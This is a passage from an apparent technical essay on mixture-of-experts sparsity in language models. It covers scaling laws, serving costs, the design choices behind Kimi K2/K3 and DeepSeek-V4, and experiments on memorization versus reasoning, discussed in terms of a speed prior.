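Krajewski's fits conflict with these results on one point that matters for a speed prior. They predict that the best dense model for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs has about 440 billion parameters, while the best sparse model has 1 trillion active ones. Choosing the sparse model would more than double the computation per token. I give more weight to Abnar and colleagues here because they varied sparsity directly, while Krajewski's figures are extrapolated so far. At equal loss, the sparse model uses less computation per token in both sets of results. A dense model would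 need about 4 billion parameters to reach the loss that Krajewski's law predicts for a sparse model with 1 billion active parameters.

### Limits from memory and hardware

In practice, memory and hardware limit how sparse developers can make their models. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated that tight memory limits reduce the best number of experts. They based their calculations on more than 280 training runs, with models of up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. They also found that sparse models can use memory more efficiently than dense ones, so a memory limit doesn't always favor a dense design.

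*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* replaced the FLOP budget with a time budget on a particular set of chips. A cluster delivers only a fraction of its theoretical maximum computation, and that fraction depends on the architecture. Very sparse models spend more time moving tokens between chips and starting small operations. In five days, four servers with Nvidia B200 chips couldn't complete the training that the FLOP-based law prescribed for models with sparsity above 96%. When each design got only the tokens it could process in that time, the best sparsity fell inside the tested range, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than at 98.5% sparsity.

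The selection therefore favors designs that run quickly on the available hardware, and FLOPs only approximate that speed. A theoretical speed prior has the same ambiguity, because the number of steps a program takes depends on the machine that runs it.

In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Tencent, ran 446 experiments and fitted a law with five variables, including the number of active parameters. The law can be used to estimate how much the need to save computation changes the design. When total size and training tokens are fixed and computation is unlimited, the best share of parameters to make active is 43% for a model with 20 billion total parameters and 20% for one with 1 trillion. A dense model isn't best even then, because making more parameters active means having fewer, larger experts.

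They then stopped increasing the active share once each extra percentage point lowered the loss by less than a set threshold. The recommended share fell to between 5% and 9%. By this estimate, taking computation into account reduces the active share by a factor of four or five, though the factor depends on the threshold the group chose. The comparison shows that some sparsity lowers the loss for a given amount of storage. The rest is there to save computation, and only that part resembles a speed prior.

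Zhao and colleagues also disagree with Krajewski about granularity. They found the lowest loss with about seven active experts at every model size, whereas Krajewski's best granularity, which equals the average number of experts per token, rises from 8 to 64 as models grow. In Zhao's experiments, loss eventually rose as experts became finer, so the router's compute doesn't explain the difference. Krajewski's formula can't represent this rise, although Krajewski's group did see worse results at G = 64 in one of their narrowest models.

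### How flat the optimum is

These disagreements matter less for developers if many designs reach almost the same loss. In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the loss rises as a design moves away from the best one. They trained more than 670 sparse models at six budgets between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Each layer had 288 experts and used eight per token, plus one that processed every token. They varied the rest of the architecture, including the length of the token vectors and how computation was divided among attention, dense blocks and sparse blocks.

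A design counted as near-optimal if its loss was within 0.1% of the lowest at that budget. The range of near-optimal vector lengths widened as the budget grew, even though the 0.1% margin shrank in absolute terms as the loss fell. The loss also barely changed as the ratio of total to active parameters varied between 18 and 25. Changing the ratio of the active experts' combined width to the vector length from 3 to 5 changed the loss by less than 0.5%.

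We can convert these percentages into training compute using Krajewski's table, where the loss falls by about 3.5% each time the budget doubles. At that rate, a design with a 0.1% higher loss needs about 2% more compute to reach the same loss, and one with a 0.5% higher loss needs about 10% more. At a loss of 2.5, a 0.1% difference is 0.0025, while Clark's test runs differed by up to 0.01 when only the random seed changed. A developer who trained each design once could therefore easily rank two near-optimal designs in the wrong order.

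The scaling laws can't settle such close comparisons either. The law from Zhao and colleagues had an average error of 0.006 on their data, and Krajewski's had a typical error of 0.015. Zhao and colleagues found that, for most common designs, the share of active experts that process every token could vary from 13% to 31% while the loss stayed within 0.001 of the best. Their law can predict that the loss is nearly flat across this range, but it isn't accurate enough to identify the best point within it.

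So developers can select for efficiency, but only coarsely. They can easily detect the difference in loss between a dense model and a good sparse one, which may be 10%. They can't reliably tell whether a model should store 18 or 25 times as many parameters as it activates, although the second choice takes 39% more storage for the same number of active parameters. A speed prior gives slightly less weight to a program that takes 2% longer, but developers treat the two programs as equal. If designs within the flat range lead networks to learn different algorithms, selection for low loss per FLOP will have little influence on which algorithms they learn.

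Wan and colleagues recommend choosing a design within the flat range that suits the hardware, for example one whose vector lengths are powers of two. Designs in this range can also be chosen for their memory use, since three of them with nearly the same computation per token had between 5.3 and 10 billion total parameters.

The loss stopped being flat and rose sharply as the number of total parameters approached the number of active ones, at which point a sparse model is almost dense. Wan and colleagues also noted that the loss varied by up to 8% between differently shaped dense models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a gap that would take several times the compute to close. They didn't vary the number of experts or how many each token used, and their largest compute budget was far below that of a production model. They measured only the loss on text prediction, so two designs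 with the same loss could still differ in what they do well.

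## How serving cost shaped Kimi K2 and other large sparse models

The scaling laws cover the computation needed to train a model. Commercial developers also pay to run the model for users, called serving or inference, and a few have published how this cost affected their designs. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the most detailed account. It describes a sparse model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active. Moonshot tested different numbers of experts and attention heads before training the model, so we can see how much loss the company accepted to save computation.

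### How serving enters the budget

Serving takes about two FLOPs per active parameter per token instead of training's six, because there are no weight changes to calculate. If a model has N active parameters, trains on D tokens and later processes S tokens for users, its lifetime computation is roughly

6ND + 2NS

The two terms are equal when S = 3D, so serving uses more compute than training once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and would reach this point after processing 46.5 trillion. S includes both users' input and the model's replies, but providers can cache the intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them. In the launch post for its later model K3, Moonshot reports that over 90% of input in coding work hits this cache. Users can therefore be billed for many more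 tokens than S.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added serving to the scaling laws for dense models. For a given quality and expected demand, they calculated the model size and amount of training data that minimize total computation and, separately, total cost in money. They found that developers who expect around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more data than would be optimal for training alone. They also trained 47 models to check the formula. Quality kept improving at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, although laws fitted at ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of the extra tokens.

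Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with 20 billion active parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as one with 10 billion trained on 3 trillion. The smaller model takes 1.8 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, compared with 1.2 × 10²³ for the larger. But it uses 20 billion fewer FLOPs per token served, so its total compute is lower once it has served more than 3 trillion tokens.

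Over a model's lifetime, each extra active parameter takes 6D FLOPs in training and 2S in serving, where D is the number of training tokens and S is the number of tokens served. When S = 3D, serving doubles the compute that the parameter requires. An extra training token takes 6N FLOPs, where N is the number of active parameters, however many users the model has. Parameters that a token doesn't use add nothing to either total, so expected demand strengthens the penalty on running time without adding one on description length.

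### Why Kimi K2 has 384 experts

Moonshot started from the design of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model with 256 experts per sparse layer. It uses eight of them for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The team trained small models with different total numbers of experts but the same number used per token. *Kimi K2* defines sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number used, so using eight of 384 experts gives a sparsity of 48 and leaves about 98% of them unused for each token.

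More experts lowered the loss throughout the tested range. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, models with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much training computation as models with 384, while those with 128 needed 1.39 times as much and those with 256 needed 1.15 times as much. Each doubling from 64 to 256 cut the computation by about the same factor, 1.2. Moonshot also tested 512 experts, which did better, but chose 384 because greater sparsity made the infrastructure more complex. Using 384 experts instead of DeepSeek-V3's 256 requires storing 50% more experts but reduces the training computation needed for the same loss by about 13%.

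This decision only partly supports the idea that developers select for models that need less computation. Moonshot held the active parameters fixed and added experts to get a lower loss, so the extra experts didn't make the model cheaper to run. In a post on the Kimi site, the company says it increased sparsity for "greater token efficiency", meaning more learning from each token of training data. Moonshot considered high-quality text scarce, and a developer short of text would want a sparser model even with unlimited computation.

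### Why Kimi K2 has 64 attention heads

The number of attention heads is a clearer example. Each attention layer has several heads, and each compares the current token with earlier ones in its own way. The heads need more computation as the text gets longer. According to *Kimi K2*, DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads per layer, about twice its number of layers, to make better use of the chips' memory bandwidth. Moonshot wanted its model to work as an agent, using tools over long sessions, and compared this design with one that had half as many heads.

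Doubling the number of attention heads lowered validation loss by 0.5% to 1.2% for the same number of training tokens, in experiments using between 1.2 × 10²⁰ and 9 × 10²⁰ training FLOPs. In the full-size model, doubling the heads would have increased inference computation by 83% for a text of 128,000 tokens. Moonshot decided that the improvement didn't justify the extra computation and used 64 heads in Kimi K2.

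These two figures come from models of very different sizes. K2's training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than 3,000 times the largest of the head experiments, so the improvement in loss that Moonshot gave up in K2 itself is an extrapolation. The 83% applies only to long texts. DeepSeek-V3 has 4.4 billion more active parameters than K2, and if the matrices for the extra heads account for the difference, they add about 9 billion FLOPs per token at any length. The rest of the increase comes from comparing each token with earlier ones and is proportional to the length of the text. On these assumptions, doubling the heads would increase FLOPs per token by about 57% at 32,000 tokens and 23% at 4,096, the length Moonshot used for most of K2's training.

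If the loss falls by about 3.5% with each doubling of training compute, as Krajewski's law predicts, then the 0.5% to 1.2% reduction from the extra heads is equivalent to using between 10% and 27% more compute. At training lengths, the extra heads would have added about that much compute. At 128,000 tokens, they would have added at least three times as much. So a developer who considered only training could reasonably have chosen either number of heads, and the deciding factor was the compute needed to serve long texts.

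The smaller design still has 61 layers, like DeepSeek-V3. It does less work per token, but each token passes through just as many layers.

Other developers have relied on Moonshot's experiments. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion total parameters, built for a government program to develop domestic AI. Its developers cited Moonshot's results and chose 64 attention heads to favor inference efficiency. The model also matches Kimi K2 in its number of layers (61), the length of its token vectors and the width of its experts. When developers copy each other, a preference for efficient inference can spread even if only one company has measured the trade-off. Several similar models are therefore not independent evidence that their design is best.

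### The large models of 2026

The table compares DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 with their successors and with other large open models. The DeepSeek-V3 figures come from Moonshot's comparison. Figures for the later models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Kimi K3* (2026), and model pages by the French developer Mistral (2025, 2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Developer's stated reason for the design |
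|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | Better use of memory bandwidth (for its heads, according to Moonshot) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | Affordable million-token texts and longer reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | Same as V4-Pro |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | Token efficiency (experts) and long-text efficiency (heads) |
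| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | More capability from the same compute |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | More capacity at the same active size, cheaper inference |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% | None on its model page |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5.0% | None on its model page |

Mistral explains slightly more about a smaller model, Mistral Small 4, which uses four of its 128 experts per token. The company says on the model's page that this design enables "efficient scaling and specialization".

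Three companies have two generations of models in the table, and each one's largest model uses more active parameters than its predecessor. The number rose by about a third from DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro and by a quarter from Mistral Large 3 to Large 4, and it more than tripled from Kimi K2 to K3. Kimi K3 activates a smaller fraction of its experts than K2 (16 of 896, compared with 8 of 384) but a larger share of its parameters. The increases in active parameters across all three companies are hard to reconcile with a simple preference for little computation per token, but they fit a preference for more performance per unit of computation.

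With long texts, a model with more active parameters can need less computation per token. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token of DeepSeek-V3.2, its immediate predecessor, and 10% of the memory for stored attention results, despite having more active parameters. V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the memory. DeepSeek achieved this by compressing the record of earlier tokens and, in some layers, having each token attend to only part of it. *DeepSeek-V4* identifies the growing computation needed for attention as the main obstacle to longer reasoning and longer tasks.

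Kimi K3 follows the same pattern. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that most of its changes replace a component with a more efficient version. Of its 93 layers, 69 use a form of attention that keeps a running summary instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. In the update K3.1 Pro, Moonshot also limited each token to at most 2,048 earlier positions in the other 24 layers. Raschka found one exception, a mechanism that lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. It adds about 4% overhead to training and 2% to inference, and Moonshot kept it because it slightly but consistently lowered the loss. The company says K3's architecture, training methods and data together made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, but it doesn't separate out the contribution of sparsity.

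In V4, one of the largest open models, DeepSeek also replaced the dense feed-forward blocks in the first few layers with sparse ones that use hash routing, like the HASH method in Clark's experiments. Hash-routed layers are the kind of sparse layer that most resembles a lookup table.

### What closed laboratories withhold

All of these models are open, meaning anyone can download their weights. Developers of closed models usually don't publish the total or active parameter counts, the number of experts, or the experiments behind the design. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware and training compute out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. Open developers may also publish some details late. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* listed K3's active-parameter count as undisclosed at launch, and Moonshot later published it in its technical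 report.

The gap matters because closed models are often the strongest. Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Closed laboratories also pay to serve their models, so they have the same reason to economize. But they may have more or different chips, and charging higher prices could let them use more computation per token. We can't determine from public evidence how they balance these factors.

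### Memory, communication and stability

A model's unused experts still take up memory. During K2's training, the weights and accumulated gradients alone filled about 6 terabytes, spread over 256 chips. The space left on each chip was too small for the intermediate results, so Moonshot moved some to ordinary computer memory and recomputed others when needed, which saved memory but required extra computation.

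The company recommends serving K3 on at least 64 accelerators with fast connections. A provider with many users can spread the cost of the memory across them, so each user's share is small, but every token still adds to the cost of computation. Someone who runs the model alone has to pay for all the memory. Very sparse designs therefore suit companies that serve large numbers of people, and these companies also gain the most from reducing S × N.

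The experts sit on different chips, and sending tokens between them can take longer than the arithmetic. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated this for several sparse models. Across 192 configurations, communication made up 89% of Kimi K3's average completion time and about 96% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. K3 has eight times as many active parameters as V4-Flash but took only 2.35 times as long on average. Although these simulated averages include poor configurations, and K3's slowest run took over 15 times as long as its fastest, they show that FLOPs can be a poor predictor of speed.

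Reducing computation in one part of a model can make communication between chips more of a problem. Moonshot tries to send tokens between chips while the chips are busy with attention, so the transfer adds no time. With half as many heads, attention finished sooner and left less time for the transfer, so the team spread the experts over groups of only 16 chips, the smallest arrangement that worked.

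*LatentMoE* (2026) describes another way around the limit. The method shortens each token's vector before sending it to the experts, then uses the savings to run more experts per token out of a larger total. In training runs with models of up to 95 billion parameters, this improved accuracy for the same computation and parameter count. The design objective counts parameters as well as FLOPs, which makes it closer to a speed prior than an objective based on FLOPs alone. Kimi K3 uses a version of the method.

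*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that designs with extremely many experts remain impractical in industry because loading weights, finding the right experts and carrying out many small matrix multiplications take too long. The survey also discusses experts of different sizes, with the router sending harder tokens to larger ones. Training could then influence how much computation each token gets, but such experts are difficult to place on chips, and the slowest ones delay the rest. These serving difficulties help keep the computation per token fixed, as in Belrose's objection.

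Unstable training has been a weaker constraint so far. While scaling up to K2, Moonshot found that some values inside the attention heads grew out of control, which can ruin a training run. But this happened more with Muon, its preferred training algorithm, than with the more common AdamW, so it is weak evidence about the effects of sparsity. Moonshot does name routing and optimization as major challenges at K3's high sparsity, but it kept the sparse design and developed new methods for balancing the experts and training the attention heads.

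New designs also require new software. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for serving models, reported that K3 broke most of the assumptions built into such software. LMSYS had to rebuild how its software stores and reuses results for the new attention layers. The need for this kind of work favors designs similar to ones that already run well, unless the expected saving is large.

### Reasoning tokens

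A developer who makes each token cheaper may spend the savings on longer chains of reasoning before each answer. At launch, Kimi K3 used its maximum reasoning effort by default. For the same amount of active-parameter computation, V4-Flash could generate almost four times as many tokens as V4-Pro.

DeepSeek's own tests suggest that, on some tasks, generating more tokens can make up for using less computation per token. With a larger reasoning budget, V4-Flash performed comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tests. It still did worse on the most difficult agent tasks and on knowledge tests, and DeepSeek attributes the knowledge gap to V4-Flash's smaller size.

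Long reasoning affects the budget in two opposite ways. It raises S, which strengthens the case for fewer active parameters. It also raises the total computation per answer, so a penalty on each token no longer limits how much a model can compute before it replies. Its effect on the longest chain of computation is a separate question.

As the text grows, attention accounts for more of the serving cost. *Kinetics* (2025) tested attention that reads only selected earlier tokens. On 50 programming problems, an idealized version that always picked the most relevant tokens was about ten times as fast at high accuracy, and a practical version was five to six times as fast. The results were similar on a mixture-of-experts model. Routing tokens to a few experts doesn't reduce the cost of attention, which explains why developers of models that are already sparse have turned to reducing it.

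### Architecture search by AI agents

Language models can now propose architectures, write the code and run the tests. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built ASI-ARCH to do this for linear attention, a family of methods whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It ran 1,773 experiments and produced 105 architectures that the group considers state of the art. The best one's improvement over DeltaNet, an existing design, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, another well-known design.

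The group judged these architectures by performance. The preference for less computation came from the people who restricted the search to linear attention. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) divides the work similarly. A person gives its agents a general direction, in this case small networks that classify images, and the agents look for higher accuracy. Starting from a network with 18.9% accuracy on a standard set of small images, they reached 94.1%. In both projects, efficiency limits which designs the agents may consider, as a hard budget would.

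Agents have also optimized directly for speed, but in hardware. *ArchAgent* (2026) describes a system that designs rules for what a processor should keep in its fast memory. In two days, the system found a rule that gave a 5.3% better speedup than the previous best on a set of Google workloads. Optimizing neural networks for speed in this way would be much closer to a speed prior than searching for accuracy within a fixed class.

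The published searches cover linear attention and small image networks, which is far from choosing the design of a trillion-parameter model. But AI already indirectly influences that choice. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a network's operations on a chip. Faster kernels can lower the cost of running an unusual architecture without changing its FLOP count, so automating this work may change which designs developers consider affordable.

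## Experiments on sparsity, memorization and reasoning

Two networks with the same loss can be good at different things. If sparse networks tend to store answers that dense ones would compute, developers who choose architectures for low loss per FLOP are also changing what their models can do.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) argues that extra experts improve memorization more than reasoning. It supports this with proofs about very small transformers and experiments on larger ones.

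### Why experts can't replace width on a graph problem

The main proof concerns a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with edges joining some of them. The network reads a list of the edges and has to decide whether any vertex has an edge to both a fixed start and a fixed destination. Jelassi and colleagues considered a transformer with a single layer, in which the experts run after the attention step. The argument has four steps:

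1. One part of the input lists the neighbors of the start, and another part lists the neighbors of the destination. The network has to find out whether the two lists overlap. If two people held one list each, they would have to exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of vertices, V, in the worst case.
2. In the transformer, the two lists come together only in the attention step. Its output is m × H numbers, where m is the width of the network (the length of a token's vector) and H is the number of attention heads. Each number holds about log N bits, where N is the length of the input.
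3. The output therefore has room for the necessary information only if m × H is at least proportional to V/log N.
4. The router and the experts see nothing except this output. If it lacks the information, no expert can recover it, however many there are.

A dense transformer of width V can solve the problem with one head. It uses one entry of the vector for each vertex, adds up the edges from both ends, and checks whether any entry received two edges.

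Jelassi and colleagues then compared dense and sparse networks with the same total number of parameters. A dense network of width m has roughly m² parameters and a sparse one of the same width with K experts has roughly K × m², so the sparse network has to be narrower by a factor of √K, or one-eighth as wide with 64 experts. If the dense network is only just wide enough for the problem, a sparse one with enough experts will be too narrow.

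This result is about width, and the lower bound applies to dense networks too. When developers add experts without making the network narrower, as they often do, the proof implies only that the extra experts don't help with this problem. The proof also covers only a single layer that answers in one pass, whereas large models have dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps.

The proofs show that sparse networks can memorize with fewer active parameters than dense ones. Suppose a network has to learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random inputs. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels and each parameter holds a limited number of bits, so a dense network needs roughly n parameters, and it uses all of them on every input. A sparse network also needs about n parameters in total, but its router can divide the inputs evenly among K experts, so that each expert memorizes only n/K of them.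 The sparse network then has about n/K + K × m active parameters, where m is the width. With a million inputs, a width of 100 and 100 experts, that is about 20,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Phone books, shortest paths and benchmarks

Jelassi and colleagues tested both halves of the theory on 12-layer transformers. For memorization, they trained the models on phone books with between 100,000 and 3 million invented names and numbers, and found the largest book from which each model could recall over 90% of the numbers. Sparse models did as well as dense ones with the same total number of parameters. A sparse model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

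The reasoning task was to find the shortest path between two vertices of a graph. The models trained on a million graphs and were tested on new graphs with 50 vertices. Accuracy depended mostly on the number of active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

The group also trained models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Sparse models again matched dense ones with the same total parameters on questions about world knowledge, but did worse on commonsense and mathematics tests. Above 159 million parameters, the sparse models also had a larger gap than the dense ones between their accuracy on math problems from the training data and on new problems, although both kinds of model had seen each training problem only once. This suggests that the sparse models had memorized more of the problems.

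Comparing models with the same total parameters puts sparse models at a disadvantage, because they use less computation. Jelassi and colleagues therefore also compared models that predicted held-out text equally well. This comparison is more relevant to a speed prior, because it holds the loss fixed and shows how each architecture reached it. The sparse models reached it with better recall of world knowledge and about equal reasoning.

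Later work supports the result on memorization. *MoRE* (2026) reused the phone-book task to test a new kind of sparse layer that stores more parameters for the same active computation. The new layer memorized more entries than an ordinary sparse layer at every size tested.

### The decline in mathematical reasoning

Jelassi and colleagues found that the benefit of experts for reasoning levels off. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that adding experts can make reasoning worse. They trained 16-layer models with widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048, 8 to 256 experts per layer, and 2, 4, 8 or 16 experts per token, testing fewer combinations at the largest width. Every model in the main sweep trained on the same 125 billion tokens: 43 billion of web text, 32 billion of mathematics, 49 billion of scientific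 and reference works, and 1 billion of code.

The group measured recall with the trivia questions in TriviaQA and with HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The group measured reasoning with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and GSM-Plus, a set of harder variations on those problems.

When the width and the number of experts per token were fixed, adding experts kept lowering the training loss and raising scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. Scores on GSM8K and GSM-Plus improved at first and then got worse, even as the training loss kept falling. Models with more active parameters reached a higher peak.

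Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better at mathematics. This advantage seems to come from the extra computation, because the number of experts per token made almost no difference when Nakamura and colleagues held the active parameters constant. Greater sparsity improved both recall and mathematics in models with few active parameters, but denser designs were better at mathematics in models with many active parameters.

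The group trained another set of models on 95 billion tokens of Python and 30 billion of web text, then tested them on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The best designs again became denser as the number of active parameters grew.

Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as commonsense reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorization. The results support a narrower distinction between tasks where scores follow the training loss and multi-step problems where scores can diverge from it.

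### Reinforcement learning and extra samples

Developers usually improve a model's reasoning after the initial training, so the decline would matter less if later stages removed it. Nakamura and colleagues tried two methods:

- **Reinforcement learning.** They trained the models further with GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that are better than the group's average. Scores rose, but the models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. Training on problems from GSM8K or from MATH, a harder set, gave the same pattern.
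- **Extra computation at test time.** They sampled 128 answers to each problem and took the most common one. This also raised scores without removing the decline. As the number of samples grew, the decline became smaller in models with eight experts per token and larger in those with two.

They also took a model trained to use two of its 128 experts per token and raised that number only after training. Using four experts sometimes improved single answers, but two remained best when the final answer came from a majority vote over the model's answers.

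The training text included GSM8K problems and synthetic variations on them, so Nakamura and colleagues repeated the experiment without these. The decline remained for both single answers and majority votes, but the pattern changed after reinforcement learning. This weakens the earlier finding on reinforcement learning, and they left explaining the change to future work.

### Tokens per parameter and learning rate

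Adding experts with a fixed number of training tokens changes more than sparsity, as the table shows for a width of 1,024 and two experts per token. The figures come from the published dimensions and count only the experts' parameters. The last column assumes the router spreads tokens evenly.

| Experts per layer | Total expert parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Tokens processed by each expert |
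|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 billion | 155 | 31 billion |
| 64 | 6.4 billion | 19 | 3.9 billion |
| 256 | 26 billion | 5 | 1 billion |

Nakamura and colleagues found that mathematical reasoning peaked at around 20 tokens per total parameter, while recall kept improving as the ratio fell. They suggest that very sparse models have too little data to train each expert well. But with 125 billion training tokens, 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to about 6 billion total parameters, so the peak could depend on either the ratio or the parameter count. Distinguishing the two requires training the same architecture on different amounts of data.

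One design, with a width of 2,048 and 16 experts, already had close to 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained it on 1 trillion tokens, eight times as many. Its score rose from 31.8% to 36.3% on GSM8K and from 18.8% to 21.4% on GSM-Plus, though both should have fallen if 20 were the best ratio for any amount of data. TriviaQA rose far more, from 27.9% to 53.5%, probably because most of the added text was general web text. By the paper's token counts, the longer run had only about twice as much mathematics as the shorter one.

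So a high ratio doesn't in itself harm reasoning. The models above 20 tokens per parameter probably did worse because they were small. No run tested whether more data would prevent the decline in models with many experts, but Nakamura and colleagues accept that a larger corpus could make sparser designs best even for reasoning. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found a similar effect of data in much smaller models. Sparse models with 20 million active parameters did worse than dense ones when trained on 400 million tokens but better when trained on 2 billion.

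Differences in training settings can also produce the same kind of gap between recall and reasoning as differences in sparsity. In a separate test, Nakamura and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the size of the initial weights. Among models with the same training loss, those with lower learning rates and smaller initial weights did better at mathematics, while recall hardly changed.

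Nakamura and colleagues used a single peak learning rate throughout the main sweep, although *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that the best learning rate falls as models become sparser. The models with the most experts may therefore have trained at too high a rate, which would have hurt their performance on mathematics in particular. Nakamura and colleagues state that the effect of sparsity persists when they control for the learning rate, but all the models in that test had 16 experts. Retuning the rate for each number of experts would be a stronger control.

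The benefit of active computation is better supported than the decline from adding experts. At the same number of tokens per parameter, models that used more experts per token consistently reasoned better, so a shortage of data can't explain the benefit. The decline could come from sparsity, scarce data, the learning rate or some combination. A developer with a fixed supply of text faces both sparsity and scarce data, since extra experts always reduce the tokens available per parameter. But a developer who can find more text or adjust the learning rate may be able to avoid much of the decline.

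### Contrary results

How good sparse models look at reasoning depends partly on which dense models researchers compare them with. This choice matters even for plain loss. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (2026), a sparse model reached a loss of 1.579, which is better than the 1.655 of a dense model with the same number of active parameters but worse than the 1.561 of a dense model with the same total number.

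In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Lo and colleagues (2026) compared sparse and dense models with equal total parameters, which is the harder comparison for sparse models. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion, and adjusted the learning rate and the shape of the network for each size. Sparse models did best with about 20% of their parameters active. At that level, a 7-billion-parameter sparse model scored 15.5% on GSM8K, compared with 13.3% for a dense model trained with almost twice the compute. On another math test, GAOKAO-Math24, the sparse model scored 15.7% and the dense model 9.9%.

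This contradicts the idea that sparse models must reason worse than dense ones of the same total size. But the gap on GSM8K is about 29 of 1,319 problems. The sparse model also needed more text, because it used less computation per token. When Li and colleagues trained it on only 68 billion distinct tokens, repeated, it scored 11.2% on GSM8K and 9.1% on GAOKAO-Math24. Both scores were lower than those of the dense model, which was trained on 130 billion distinct tokens.

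The results for their sparser models agree better with Nakamura's. With less than 20% of parameters active, the sparse models did worse than the dense one in every category. After fine-tuning on example answers, they overtook it on knowledge tests but remained behind in mathematics. The large models of 2026 activate far less than 20% of their parameters, although developers don't usually choose between sparse and dense designs of equal total size.

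*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026), a study from Meta, compared models with 0.3, 0.6 and 1 billion active parameters at equal training compute. The average score on GSM8K and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, kept improving as the ratio of total to active experts rose up to 16, the highest ratio tested. With 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs of training compute, sparse models with 0.3 billion active parameters outperformed a dense model with 1 billion.

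These models had plenty of data. At that budget, the 0.3-billion model with a ratio of 8 was trained on about 280 billion tokens, or more than 200 per total parameter. In Nakamura's sweep, adding experts also improved mathematics when data were this plentiful. The Meta results therefore leave open a decline at greater sparsity or with less data, but they rule out the simple claim that experts help only memorization.

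Chen and colleagues also tested the opposite tradeoff with looped models, which store less and compute more by running the same block of layers several times on each token. A looped model with 1.3 billion total parameters, running its block four times, scored 41.5% on GSM8K, close to the 42.9% of an ordinary sparse model with 2.9 billion. On TriviaQA it scored 27.1%, compared with 39.8% for the sparse model. Repeated computation made up for the missing parameters in reasoning but not in recall. Some of the difference in recall may come from training data, though, because the looped model was trained on about half as many tokens.

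Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Tencent one, studied how sparse models handle new combinations of familiar skills. They question the assumption that activating as few experts as possible is enough to handle these combinations. Nakamura and colleagues cite an earlier version of the work as evidence that using more experts per token can help, but note that it didn't find the decline they observed.

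### From small models to the sparse models of 2026

The sparsest designs in Nakamura's sweep used two of 256 experts, a smaller share than in Kimi K2 or K3. The sweep covers the sparsity of production models, but not their size or training. K2 trained on about 15 tokens per total parameter, slightly below Nakamura's peak of 20, so the large budgets of commercial developers don't necessarily remove the shortage of data. It is unknown whether the peak stays at 20 for models this large.

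Very sparse models can reason well about math despite doing little computation per token, but they may need many tokens to do so. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-Next, which activates 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters, on four sets of math problems. The model answered 88.0% correctly with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per problem, 77.3% with 16,000 and 60.2% with 8,000. Two models in the same study with around four times as many active parameters lost accuracy more steeply as the limit was lowered, so the need for long answers isn't specific to the sparsest designs. There was no dense version of Qwen3-Next to compare it with.

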